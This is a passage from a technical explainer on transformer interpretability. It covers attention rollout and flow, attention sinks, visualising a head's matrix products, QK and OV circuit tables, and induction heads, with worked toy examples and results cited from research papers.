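Since the vectors in deep layers mix information from many tokens, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace attention back to the input tokens. For each layer, they average the attention patterns of all heads and mix in the identity matrix I, to account for what each position keeps in its residual stream:

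Ā = 0.5 A + 0.5 I.

Attention rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, then multiplies the results from the last layer back to the first. Suppose a text has two tokens, and position 1 can only attend to itself. Position 2 puts 0.8 of its attention on position 1 and 0.2 on itself in layer 1, then 0.4 on position 1 and 0.6 on itself in layer 2. Averaging with the identity changes the second rows of the two matrices to (0.4, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.8). Rollout then gives token 1 a share of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52 in the final vector at position 2, more than the 0.4 in the layer-2 map.

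Attention flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow back to each token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so token 1 gets 0.2 by one path and 0.4 by the other, or 0.6 in total. Token 2 also gets 0.6. These totals don't have to add up to 1, because the method calculates each token's flow separately.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" token and measured the effect on the probability of the right answer. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The improvement didn't carry over well to a sentiment classifier based on a smaller version of BERT, where they compared the methods with gradients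 instead and none had a correlation above 0.14.

Rollout has the same problem as raw weights. On B B C, it would assign one sixth of the last position's vector to each B, though the head moved nothing. Averaging the heads can hide a specialised one. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) describes the result as an approximation, not as the way the model's vectors change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that the map also doesn't depend on which class one wants to explain. Nie and colleagues found the same fault in guided backpropagation.

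GPT-style models pose a further problem because their causal mask makes early tokens visible to more positions. Abnar and Zuidema warn that both rollout and attention flow will favour these tokens unless one corrects for this. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such models and compared it with a method that changes the attention on each token and measures the effect on the output. On a question-answering dataset, rollout's average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the other method. The comparison left out attention flow because it required too much computation, which grows with the fourth power of the text's length.

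More recent work tries to include the rest of the layer. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) uses integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the real one, giving contributions that sum to the total change in the output. It applies this method first from the tokens' vectors to each head's output, then from the heads' outputs through the MLP to the layer's final vectors. Multiplying the two sets of contributions and summing over heads gives each token's total, which the paper compares with the result of treating the whole layer as one step.

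The results depend on the baseline. The average distance between the two calculations was 0.214 when the baseline replaced every token's vector with that of the token under study, and about 0.77 when the baseline was zero. Suzuki and colleagues warn, however, that these distances are not on a common scale. The first baseline also always makes a token's contribution to itself zero, so they must estimate that contribution separately. They tested the method only on BERT. Agreement between two versions of a calculation also isn't evidence that either matches the effect of an intervention.

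### Attention sinks

In many of the thumbnails in Vig's model view of GPT-2, every token attends only to the first one. In *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, Vig (2019) guessed that a head does this when the text doesn't contain the feature it responds to. Vig and Belinkov found that 57% of GPT-2's attention went to the first token on average, and over 97% in some heads. They excluded attention to the first token from their analysis.

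Researchers now call such a token an attention sink. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual explanation. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head has to assign all its weight even when no token is relevant, and the first token is always available. BERT's separator seems to serve the same purpose. In the head that links direct objects to their verbs, most words that aren't nouns attend to the separator.

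Clark and colleagues doubted that the separator collects information about the passage for other heads to use, because in the relevant heads over 90% of the separators' own attention goes to themselves and each other. From layer 5 onwards, changing the attention on a separator also had very little effect on BERT's loss, which fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that the separator's vectors are short.

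If sinks occur because attention weights must add up to 1, removing that constraint should weaken them. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* reports something like this in its mathematical model. With ordinary softmax, heads that don't focus on the relevant token have to focus on irrelevant ones, and adding 1 to the denominator reduces this. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes another option, a gate that can shut off a head's output regardless of its attention pattern.

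This explains why a sink would be useful to a model, but not how one forms. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) followed the first token through Llama-2-7B. Attention to it was low at first, then jumped at around layer 2, where the length of its vector also rose sharply. The paper concludes that the long vector triggers the sink. The timing is consistent with that, but a shared cause could also produce both changes. The token's meaning doesn't seem to matter, since sinks also appear in sequences of random tokens.

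Sinks aren't always at the start, and their strength varies. *Surgery* (2026) reports a strong sink in one head of the last layer of Llama3-8B-Instruct and a weak one in a head of the first layer. In diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right, sinks move between rounds and often fall on blanks or mask tokens. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) found that the moving sink consistently has the smallest norm. This seems to conflict with the long vector in Llama-2-7B, unless the two papers measure different vectors, since a token can have a long vector in the residual stream but a short value vector in a head.

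It's also unclear whether sinks hold any information. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes two views in the literature, one that the sink is a null position and the other that the model stores information there for later use. According to recent work cited in *BOS Summary* (2026), the sink in models that process images and text carries global information that affects the output. If that is right, leaving the first token out of an attention map, as Vig and Belinkov did, could hide part of what a head does.

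A model can depend on an attention sink even when the sink adds nothing to the head's output. Xiao and colleagues, who named the phenomenon, were trying to save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens available to the model. The model's prediction error rose by orders of magnitude as soon as the first few tokens dropped out, and keeping four of them fixed the problem. One likely reason is that softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, so removing the sink increases the weights on the other tokens. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a sink with a value of zero and 0.05 on each of two other tokens, removing the sink raises those two weights to 0.5 each and makes the head's output ten times as large.

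## What can be seen by drawing the matrix multiplications themselves?

An attention map shows one matrix, but a head multiplies several matrices to produce it and two more to use it. In September 2023, PyTorch presented mm, a browser tool that draws all of these multiplications in three dimensions and colours each number by its value.

### A product as a cube

The product of two matrices L and R has the entry Σ_k L_ik R_kj at row i and column j. The formula has three indices, so mm gives each one its own axis. L, R and the result lie on three faces of a box. Each point inside the box holds one product L_ik R_kj, and the products along a line in the k direction add up to the entry where that line meets the result's face.

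For example, if L has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and R has rows (3, 0) and (1, 2), the interior holds eight products and the result has rows (5, 4) and (1, 2). mm can animate these products in several orders.

| Animation | What each step uses | First step in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Dot products | One row of L and one column of R | The entry 5 |
| Matrix-vector products | All of L and one column of R | The column (5, 1) |
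| Vector-matrix products | One row of L and all of R | The row (5, 4) |
| Summed outer products | One column of L and one row of R | A whole matrix, with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0) |

In the last animation, a plane sweeps through the cube from back to front. The second step adds a matrix with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2), which completes the result. Each outer product has rank 1, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one row, so a sum of d outer products has rank at most d.

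A head's score matrix is a sum of outer products, one for each entry of the query and key vectors, so its rank can't exceed the head dimension. The hand-computed toy head has a head dimension of 1, so its score matrix is a single outer product. Each head in GPT-2 small has a dimension of 64, so its score matrix has rank at most 64 however long the text is. Li and Yao (2026), in *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry*, found that the effective rank of GPT-2's score matrices, which gives less weight to minor directions, stayed moderate as texts got longer. This is partly unavoidable because the rank can't exceed 64.

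### Six products in one head

To draw a chain of multiplications, mm uses the result face of one cube as an argument face of the next. It uses row vectors, so the matrices appear in reverse order and each weight matrix is the transpose of the earlier one. If X is the head's input, with one row per token, the six products are:

1. Q = X W_Q
2. Kᵀ = W_Kᵀ Xᵀ
3. V = X W_V
4. Q Kᵀ, which becomes the attention pattern A after scaling, masking and softmax
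5. A V
6. (A V) W_O

The drawing resembles a windmill, with products 4 and 5 at the hub and the other four as blades.

This layout makes it easier to see how to divide the work between processors. Suppose we cut the rows of X into eight blocks and give each processor one block of queries. The cut continues through Q, A and the output, but it doesn't divide W_Q, Kᵀ, V or W_O, so every processor needs all of those four matrices. For long texts, Kᵀ and V become large, so the Blockwise Parallel Transformer also cuts along the keys.

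PyTorch points out that softmax has to take a whole row into account before it can normalise any part of it, so it isn't quite enough for each processor to multiply its part of A by its part of V and then add up the partial results. The drawing makes this look sufficient because the cubes show how matrix products depend on each other, and softmax isn't a matrix product.

### Two heads of GPT-2

PyTorch's main example is head 4 in layer 5 of GPT-2 small (counting from 0), run on 256 tokens of web text. The attention pattern has a strong diagonal, so tokens attend mostly to themselves and the few tokens before them. The first column is also filled, so the first token is an attention sink. Later in the text, attention alternates between the first token and the nearby ones.

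An ordinary attention map would show all of this. mm also shows how attention affects the values. The product A V looks like a vertically smeared copy of V, with bands where several consecutive tokens attend heavily to the same earlier token.

In both the query and key matrices, many of the 64 columns hardly change from token to token. PyTorch describes the matrices as strikingly low-rank and suggests that only a small subset of the columns may drive the head's attention.

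However, a constant column has different effects in the two matrices. If column m of the keys is c for every token, it adds the same amount, q_im c/√d, to every score in row i. This doesn't change the row's softmax, so the column has no effect. If column m of the *queries* is c and the keys vary, it adds c k_jm/√d to the score of token j in every row. Some tokens then get more attention from every query, which is one way a head could fill the first column of its attention matrix.

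The second example, head 2 in layer 0, spreads its attention almost evenly. If all its scores were equal, each of the first i tokens would get a weight of 1/i at position i, and A V would be a running average of the values. The PyTorch post notes that large parts of A V look the same all the way down the text, even though V doesn't, and calls this puzzling because each row averages a different stretch of text.

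This may simply be because running averages settle quickly. If the values vary independently around a fixed mean, the average of the first 100 varies only a tenth as much as a single value.

PyTorch also suggests that a computation requiring less compute might be able to replace this head, because most of the head's output seems to be the same for every token. Mean ablation would test this directly by replacing the head's output with its average. If the model's predictions barely changed, a constant vector could do most of what the even attention does. PyTorch doesn't report such a test, so this remains a hypothesis.

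### Are queries and keys really low-rank?

Researchers usually check this by finding the directions along which the vectors vary most, often with singular value decomposition, and counting how many account for most of the variation. Balasubramanian (*All Routes Lead to Collapse*, 2026) did this for the keys of GPT-2 small, the model in PyTorch's examples. On average across layers, 8 of the 64 directions accounted for 77% of the variation, compared with 29% for random vectors.

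The result is less dramatic in larger models. *Loki* (Singhania, Singh and colleagues, 2024) examined keys from 11 models on three collections of English text. In models with a head dimension of 128, it took about 80 directions on average to reach 90% of the variance. Early layers needed fewer, and the results were consistent across the collections. *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (2026) is one of the few studies to measure queries too. In Qwen3-0.6B, queries and keys typically needed 50 to 60 of 128 directions, and keys needed slightly fewer than queries.

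*SD-Cache* (2026) reports medians of 43 directions for keys and 77 for values in Qwen3-4B Instruct, against 103 for random vectors. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because *SD-Cache* subtracts each document's average and leaves out the attention sink. Still, all of them suggest that keys vary along fewer directions than they could. PyTorch's impression was right in that sense, but keys are only loosely low-rank, since reaching 90% takes between a third and nearly two thirds of the directions.

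The weights themselves aren't low-rank. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found that every query and key matrix in GPT-2 small has the full rank of 64, and their average effective rank is also fairly close to 64. This suggests that the concentration comes largely from the vectors the model feeds into these matrices.

Directions with high key variance can also have little influence on attention. If three keys are (10, 0), (−10, 0) and (0, 1), nearly all the variation is in the first coordinate. But with a query of (0, 2), that coordinate adds nothing to the scores, and the third key scores highest. *SAKI-RoPE* (2026) shows that this matters in practice in LLaMA-3.1-8B, where approximate scores based on the 32 directions with the most key variance recovered only about 75% of the 64 tokens with the highest exact scores.

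PyTorch also suggested that a few columns drive attention. In *Not All Dimensions Are Equal*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the average absolute size of each term q_m k_m in the dot product. In one head of Qwen2.5-0.5B, two of the 64 columns accounted for 46–49% of the total at every text length tested. A head of GPT-2 Medium showed a similar concentration over more columns. However, this measure also counts terms that are equal for all keys, which cancel in the softmax. It is therefore better evidence that a few columns dominate the scores than that they determine where the head attends.

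The columns also depend partly on how the model stores its vectors. *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026), which describes a way to compress stored keys, reports that large values persist in a few fixed columns across tokens. The method subtracts an average key, which doesn't affect the softmax output, then rotates the queries and keys together to spread the remaining large values over all the columns. Apart from rounding errors, the attention pattern stays the same. If PyTorch had drawn the rotated matrices, the columns might not have been visible. A rotation doesn't change how many directions the vectors vary along, so the measurements above are more reliable than the look of the columns.

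### Queries and keys from many texts

mm draws one text at a time. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AttentionViz*, instead put the queries and keys from 200 sentences, about 10,000 points, into one scatterplot for each head. They wanted queries to appear close to the keys they attend to. Distance and dot product are related by

‖q − k‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖k‖² − 2 q · k,

so if all queries had the same length and all keys had the same length, closer pairs would always have higher scores.

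Query and key vectors vary in length, and in some heads the queries and keys form two separate clouds. Yeh and colleagues therefore make two adjustments that leave the attention pattern unchanged. They add the same vector to every key so that the two clouds share a centre. This shift only adds a constant to each row of scores. They also multiply every query by a number c and divide every key by c, choosing c so that distances match dot products as well as possible, especially for nearby pairs.

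After this, the average rank correlation between distance and dot product was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2, where −1 would be perfect. The toy head shows how distance can fail to match dot product. The query of C and the key of A are both 2, so they correctly appear in the same place. The query of B and the keys of B and C are all 0, so they also appear together. But a query of 0 gives every key the same score, so on the text A B C, B divides its attention equally between A and itself.

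AttentionViz draws the points by reducing their 64 dimensions to two or three. It offers PCA, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, and t-SNE and UMAP, which are designed mainly to keep neighbouring points together. Yeh and colleagues found several recurring shapes in its plots of BERT.

| Shape | Attention pattern |
|---|---|
| Spiral, with later tokens nearer the centre | By position, often to the next token |
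| Many small clumps | By position, often more strictly than in spirals |
| Queries and keys that overlap | To the same token, including its other occurrences |
| Layers of queries and keys, like a sandwich | To the start, middle and end of the text |

The sandwich appeared only in some later layers, on a dataset where the model compares two sentences. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the heads that show it find the boundary between the sentences.

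Yeh and colleagues also studied a transformer that classifies images by processing each one as a grid of patches. In the plot of one head, each patch's query lay almost on top of its own key, and the attention map confirmed that patches attended to themselves. They then compared the head's query and key weights and found a correlation of 0.94. This supports the hypothesis suggested by the plot, and it doesn't depend on the projection used to draw it.

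In many GPT-2 heads, queries and keys have very different lengths, and none of the experts interviewed could explain why. The difference may matter for training, but it doesn't affect attention by itself, since rescaling the queries and keys can remove it without changing the scores.

One expert questioned whether to trust the shapes at all, since t-SNE and UMAP distort distances. Some distortion is unavoidable, because 65 points can all be equally far apart in 64 dimensions but only three can on a flat page. A plot may therefore put unrelated points together or split up a group. Neighbouring points may also come from different sentences, in which case they can't attend to each other. Yeh and colleagues checked the spirals by colouring the points by position and looking at attention in individual sentences. This is good evidence that those heads attend by position, but the spiral shape may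 be partly due to the projection.

### Size and missing names

Even for GPT-2 small, these drawings soon become too large. At 256 tokens, the six cubes of one head contain about 59 million products. At the model's full length of 1,024 tokens, the cube for Q Kᵀ alone contains 67 million, and the model has 144 heads. PyTorch's drawing of a whole layer, including its MLP, used random values, left out the separate heads and reduced every dimension to a quarter of its size. It shows the relative sizes of the parts, but nothing about what a trained layer does. AttentionViz can show all 144 heads at once, but preparing each language dataset takes about three hours on a data-centre GPU. Like BertViz, it leaves out the value vectors.

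Neither tool labels the directions in a query or key. Someone looking at mm can see that a column of Q is constant, but not which property of the text it represents, if any. This is partly because mm multiplies the text by W_Q and W_K before it multiplies Q by Kᵀ. The same scores can be computed as X (W_Q W_Kᵀ) Xᵀ, where the product in parentheses doesn't depend on the text.

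## What do the products of a head's weight matrices show?

In terms of the product W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, a head's attention score is

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √d.

The value and output matrices combine in the same way. The head's output at position i is

h_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V.

Elhage and colleagues based their account of transformers on these two products, which separate where a head looks from what it moves.

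Running a model this way would be very slow, but the products remove some of the arbitrariness of the separate matrices. The toy head from earlier had two interchangeable pairs of W_Q and W_K, and both give the same W_QK. It has a 4 in the row for C and column for A, and zeros everywhere else. W_OV also has a single non-zero entry, a 3 in the row for B and column for A.

In GPT-2 small, each product is a 768 × 768 matrix whose rows and columns have no labels, because the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues extend the products so that the rows and columns correspond to tokens.

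### A one-layer model as a sum of paths

Consider a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP, and ignore normalisation and position for now. If t_i is the one-hot vector for the token at position i, the residual stream starts as W_E t_i. Each head then adds its output, and W_U turns the sum into logits. Multiplying this out gives

logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j.

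Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion, because each term follows one path from a token to the logits. The first term is the direct path, which skips the attention layer and can only capture which tokens tend to follow which. Each other term passes through one head. The attention patterns also depend on the tokens, through W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, so every head has two tables with a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary.

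| Table | Formula | What an entry gives | Non-zero entry in the toy head |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK | W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E | The score (before scaling) when one token attends to another | C attending to A: 4 |
| OV | W_U W_OV W_E | The change in a token's logit if the head attends only to a given token | A raising B: 3 |

The toy head's tables equal its W_QK and W_OV because the embeddings are one-hot and the unembedding copies the residual stream. A reader can get the rule "A … C, then B" from the two entries together, without running the model on any text.

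Softmax is the only non-linear step left in this model. If we run the model once and hold the resulting attention patterns fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

### Skip-trigrams and their errors

Elhage and colleagues call such a rule a skip-trigram, because it links three tokens with a gap after the first. They found many by looking for large entries in the tables of trained one-layer models. One makes "nes" more likely after "Israel … K", as in "Knesset", Israel's parliament. Most of the heads' capacity went to copying. For example, some heads attend from the fragment "R" back to " Ralph" and make "alph" more likely, which completes the name.

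The split into two tables also causes predictable errors. If a head attends from both "in" and "at" back to "keep", it can help predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But the OV table's output depends only on the attended token, "keep", so the head promotes both "mind" and "bay" in each case, including the wrong phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The direct path could favour "mind" after "in", but it would do so whether or not "keep" appeared earlier.

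A second head could fix this by handling one of the two phrases. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains that this fails when the skip-trigrams with the same first token outnumber the heads, and that a model may then spread them across combinations of heads.

Softmax makes the rules in the tables compete, so the tables are not a complete list of independent rules. On the text A B C, the toy head puts 0.965 of its attention on A and adds 2.89 to the logit of B. If we put 50 B's between A and C, the entry for C attending to A is still 4, but the attention weight on A falls to 54.6/105.6, or 0.52, and the head adds only 1.55.

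Models can use this competition. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on sequences where one name appears twice and another once, to predict the name that appears once. "John Mary Mary" should lead to "John", and "John Mary John" to "Mary". A list of rules that only check which names appeared would give the same answer to both.

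With one head, the model gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. With two heads in the same layer, it was always right. One head raised the probability of both names, while the other mostly raised the correct name's probability and lowered the incorrect one's.

This model also had position embeddings, so it could have used rules such as "lower whichever name comes third". A model of the same design without position embeddings still reached about 70% accuracy, which is better evidence that one attention layer can do more than look up skip-trigrams.

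### Positive eigenvalues as a sign of copying

GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so each table has about 2.5 billion entries. A table for the larger gpt-oss model would have about 40 billion. Storing the tables as products of thin matrices takes far less space, but nobody can read them in full. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding a one-layer model this way to understanding a huge linear regression, where every number has a clear meaning but there are too many to hold in mind at once.

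The largest entries are also an imperfect guide. Adding a constant to a whole row of scores doesn't change the softmax output, so scores for different query tokens aren't directly comparable. And a head may have a zero entry for a useful rule because another head already implements it.

Elhage and colleagues therefore looked for a single number to show whether a head copies. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M, with eigenvalue λ, if Mv = λv. If M is an OV table and λ is positive, v describes a mixture of tokens that raises the logits of that same mixture. The mixture might be the capitalised and uncapitalised forms of a single word, or all plural words.

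The toy head's OV table maps A to 3 times B, and maps B and C to zero. All its eigenvalues are zero, which is consistent with the head never promoting the token it attends to. If we change W_O to make the head write A instead of B, the table maps A to 3 times A, and one eigenvalue becomes 3.

To score a whole table, one can calculate Σλ_i / Σ|λ_i|, which is 1 when all the eigenvalues λ_i are positive and −1 when all are negative. A random matrix should have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, so its score should be near 0. The original toy head has no score because its eigenvalues are all 0. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one of Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models were copying to a significant degree, which agreed with their reading of the tables.

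A token can lower its own logit even when every eigenvalue is positive. Suppose a table for two tokens has rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4). Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so it scores 1, but attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal, so a positive total means only that tokens promote themselves on average.

It's also unclear what should count as copying. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. These heads help the model choose pronouns and verb forms, but they don't copy a particular token.

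### Heads that read from other heads

In a model with two attention layers, the second layer reads a residual stream that includes the first layer's outputs. If a first-layer head has added h_i and h_j at two positions, the second-layer score (before scaling) is

(x_i + h_i)ᵀ W_QK (x_j + h_j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j + h_iᵀ W_QK x_j + x_iᵀ W_QK h_j + h_iᵀ W_QK h_j.

Only the first term compares the original tokens. In the second term, the first-layer head has changed the query, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-composition. In the third it has changed the key (K-composition), and in the fourth it has changed both. A third kind of composition, V-composition, occurs when the second-layer head moves information that the first-layer head has already moved.

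V-composition creates a "virtual attention head" with attention pattern A²A¹ and OV matrix W_OV² W_OV¹, where the superscripts are layer numbers. If one head attends to the subject of a clause and another to the previous clause, together they could fetch the subject of the previous clause. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, so many such combinations are possible.

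To measure composition from the weights, Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrices of two heads and compare the size of the product with the sizes of the two matrices. For K-composition, this is

‖W_QK² W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_QK²‖ ‖W_OV¹‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They then subtract the value they would expect from random matrices.

In their two-layer model, the only composition this seemed to show was K-composition between several second-layer heads and a single first-layer head. They later found a bug in their software. The corrected figure still shows that connection, but two of the second-layer heads also read from another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens.

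They tested V-composition separately by holding the attention patterns fixed and removing the virtual heads' contributions, which had little effect on the model's loss. The results can be quite different in other models. Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each on the name task. Removing Q-composition lowered its accuracy by about 100%, removing V-composition by 93%, and removing K-composition by 27%.

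### An induction head, step by step

The second-layer heads that used K-composition were induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If "Potters" splits into "Pot" and "ters", an induction head can help predict "ters" the second time "Pot" appears. A copying head in a one-layer model cannot look up what followed the current token earlier in the text, so it can only promote tokens that plausibly come next.

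In a minimal version, the residual stream has three entries for the current token (A, B or C) and three, initially zero, for the previous token. The text is A B C A, preceded by a special start token with no entries of its own.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends one position back and copies that token into the "previous token" entries. At B, these entries now contain A.
2. In the second layer, the induction head's query uses the current token and its key uses the previous token. Its score (after scaling) is 4 if they match and 0 if they don't.
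3. The head's W_OV raises the logit of the attended token by 3 times the attention weight.

| Position | Current token | Previous token | Score from the last A | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | None | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | A | None (start) | 0 | 0.017 |
| 3 | B | A | 4 | 0.932 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 | 0.017 |
| 5 | A | C | 0 | 0.017 |

The head adds 2.80 to the logit of B. The logit of A reaches only 1.10, including 1 from the direct path, so the model predicts B.

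An attention map of the second layer would show the last A attending to B, but not that it does so because the *key* at B's position contains information about the previous A. Elhage and colleagues use this example to show that attention maps can be both informative and misleading. The induction head's map shows quite well which token it copies, but someone who looked only at the previous-token head's map would miss what that head is for.

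We can see the connection by multiplying the induction head's W_QK by the previous-token head's W_OV. In this example, W_QK alone has only zero eigenvalues, because it compares two different sets of entries. W_OV moves tokens from the first set to the second, so the product W_QK W_OV compares tokens with themselves. When we divide this product by √d, as we do the scores, it has three eigenvalues of 4 and three of 0.

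Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in their trained model, where all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both this product and their OV tables. They considered whether this was circular, since they had chosen the heads for strong K-composition, but a strong connection could just as easily have had negative eigenvalues.

When the model was run on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary language statistics don't help, the induction heads still attended to the token after the previous occurrence of the current token. Real induction heads can also match and copy inexactly, for example by using related words.

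### Induction heads in larger models

Interventions suggest that induction heads play a similar role in larger models, at least on some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the outputs of all the induction heads to zero while three models predicted synthetic token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

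It's less clear how much of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt, induction heads explain. Some heads, called function-vector heads, carry a summary of the task shown by the prompt's examples, such as translating a word into French. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared the two types on 19 language tasks, leaving out heads that scored highly as both, and found that function-vector heads mattered more.

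Whether function-vector heads or induction heads matter more depends on the measure. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found in three models that removing function-vector heads hurt performance on tasks with a few examples more than removing induction heads did. Models usually predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because they have more context for them, and removing induction heads reduced this advantage more.

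Path expansion has also been useful for diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens, so the position being predicted has no token of its own to match. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) split the attention scores of induction heads in six such models into contributions from different sources. The largest, between 2.7 and 8.3, came from comparing the neighbours of the masked position with the neighbours of an earlier one. Every other contribution was below 2.4. Both the query and the key relied on first-layer heads, so these models use Q- and K-composition together.

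### The same products in terms of features

Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021, before researchers had a practical way of extracting features from superposition. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Olah restates their main ideas in terms of features. Each feature X may have a related feature prev(X), which means that X was present at the previous token, and another, say(X), which makes the model produce an output with property X.

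| Head | What it does with features |
|---|---|
| Copying head | OV turns X into say(X) |
| Previous-token head | OV turns X into prev(X) |
| Induction head | QK matches X in the query with prev(X) in the key; OV turns X into say(X) |

This helps explain why the eigenvalue test worked. In a small model, token embeddings are roughly the simplest early features, and the unembedding gives the matching say(X) features. Multiplying W_OV by both isolates the part of the head that connects each X to its own say(X). If the head copies, that part has large positive diagonal entries.

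It also suggests that the test should fail for some heads in the middle of a deep model. Such a head may turn one abstract feature into another, and neither may resemble a token's embedding, so the head could copy perfectly while its OV table looked like noise. Olah's post describes what these matrices should look like but doesn't measure them, and Anthropic asks readers to treat it like a colleague's informal remarks at a lab meeting.

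### Naming a head from its weights

Despite this problem, researchers have used token tables to describe heads in full-size models. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) projected the QK and OV matrices of GPT-2 medium onto pairs of tokens and looked at the 50 largest entries for some heads. They found heads that seemed to deal with gender, geography, spelling and parts of words. But they chose these few heads by hand from 384, so we can't tell from their examples how many heads are readable.

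Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, made this more systematic. They collected token pairs for 20 relations, such as country to capital ("France" and "Paris"). A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs for which its OV table ranks the second token among the top few for the first. They counted a head as implementing the relation if it scored at least 15%.

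To check the scores, they ran six models on simple prompts that mention the first token and looked at what each head promoted. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between the weight-based scores and the heads' behaviour was above 0.7 for most relations, but only 0.46 for matching products to companies. For a word's last letter, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the heads could attend to the rest of the prompt, so some heads may do different things in context.

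They also removed up to 150 of the highest-scoring heads for a relation and tested the model on questions that depend on that relation. The table gives some of the accuracies for Pythia 12B.

| Relation | All heads | Without the relation's heads | Without random heads | Other relations, before and after removing this one's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89%, 90% |
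| Word to first letter | 91% | 34% | 87% | 91%, 74% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92%, 63% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95%, 88% |

The result for capitals is impressive because the model could still do the other tasks. The heads for comparatives seem less specialised, since removing them also hurt other tasks considerably. Performance often dropped less in the Llama models.

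This approach can only find relations that someone thought to look for. To describe heads without a predefined list of relations, Elhelo and Geva found the 30 tokens whose embeddings each head's W_OV enlarged most, listed the top five outputs for each token, and asked GPT-4o whether there was a pattern. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, including a head that maps "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". In 80% of the cases in a human study, GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern.

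The descriptions may depend heavily on which entries are listed. In GPT-2 XL, the pairs chosen this way had almost no overlap with the largest entries in the table (an average of 0.01, where 1 means identical lists). The method also worked less well for early layers, where it found patterns in 20–60% of heads. And it leaves out W_QK, so it describes what a head would do with a token but not when the head attends to that token.

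Another approach uses the singular vectors of W_QK and W_OV, which split each matrix into separate directions and don't require a vocabulary.

### What the products leave out

The exact path expansion applies to a very simple model. Current models also have MLP layers, normalisation and usually rotary position encoding, each of which affects the products differently.

MLP layers contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. We can multiply weights up to the input of a neuron in the first MLP layer to see how much each attended token raises or lowers that input. But the neuron applies a non-linear function, so we can't multiply its input weights by its output weights to get a single table. Heads in later layers receive the results of these functions as well as the original embeddings. Some researchers partly allow for this by passing the embeddings through the first MLP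 layer before building the tables.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a residual-stream vector, divides by its standard deviation σ, and then applies learned weights and biases. Everything except the division can go into the neighbouring matrices. With the mean already subtracted and the biases left out, the attention score is

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / (σ_i σ_j √d).

Dividing by σ_i makes position i's attention sharper or flatter, but dividing by σ_j can change which token gets the most attention. In the toy head, if σ is 2 for A and 1 for the other tokens, C's score for A falls from 4 to 2, and its attention weight on A falls from 0.965 to 0.79. Changing only the size of vectors can therefore alter the attention pattern, although Dar and colleagues justify leaving normalisation out on the grounds that it doesn't change their direction.

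In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured a similar problem at the output of GPT-2 small. They estimated each head's direct effect on the correct token's logit while holding σ fixed, as researchers usually do, and compared this with the effect of removing the head's output and recalculating σ. On average, the two differed by 49% of the effect's size.

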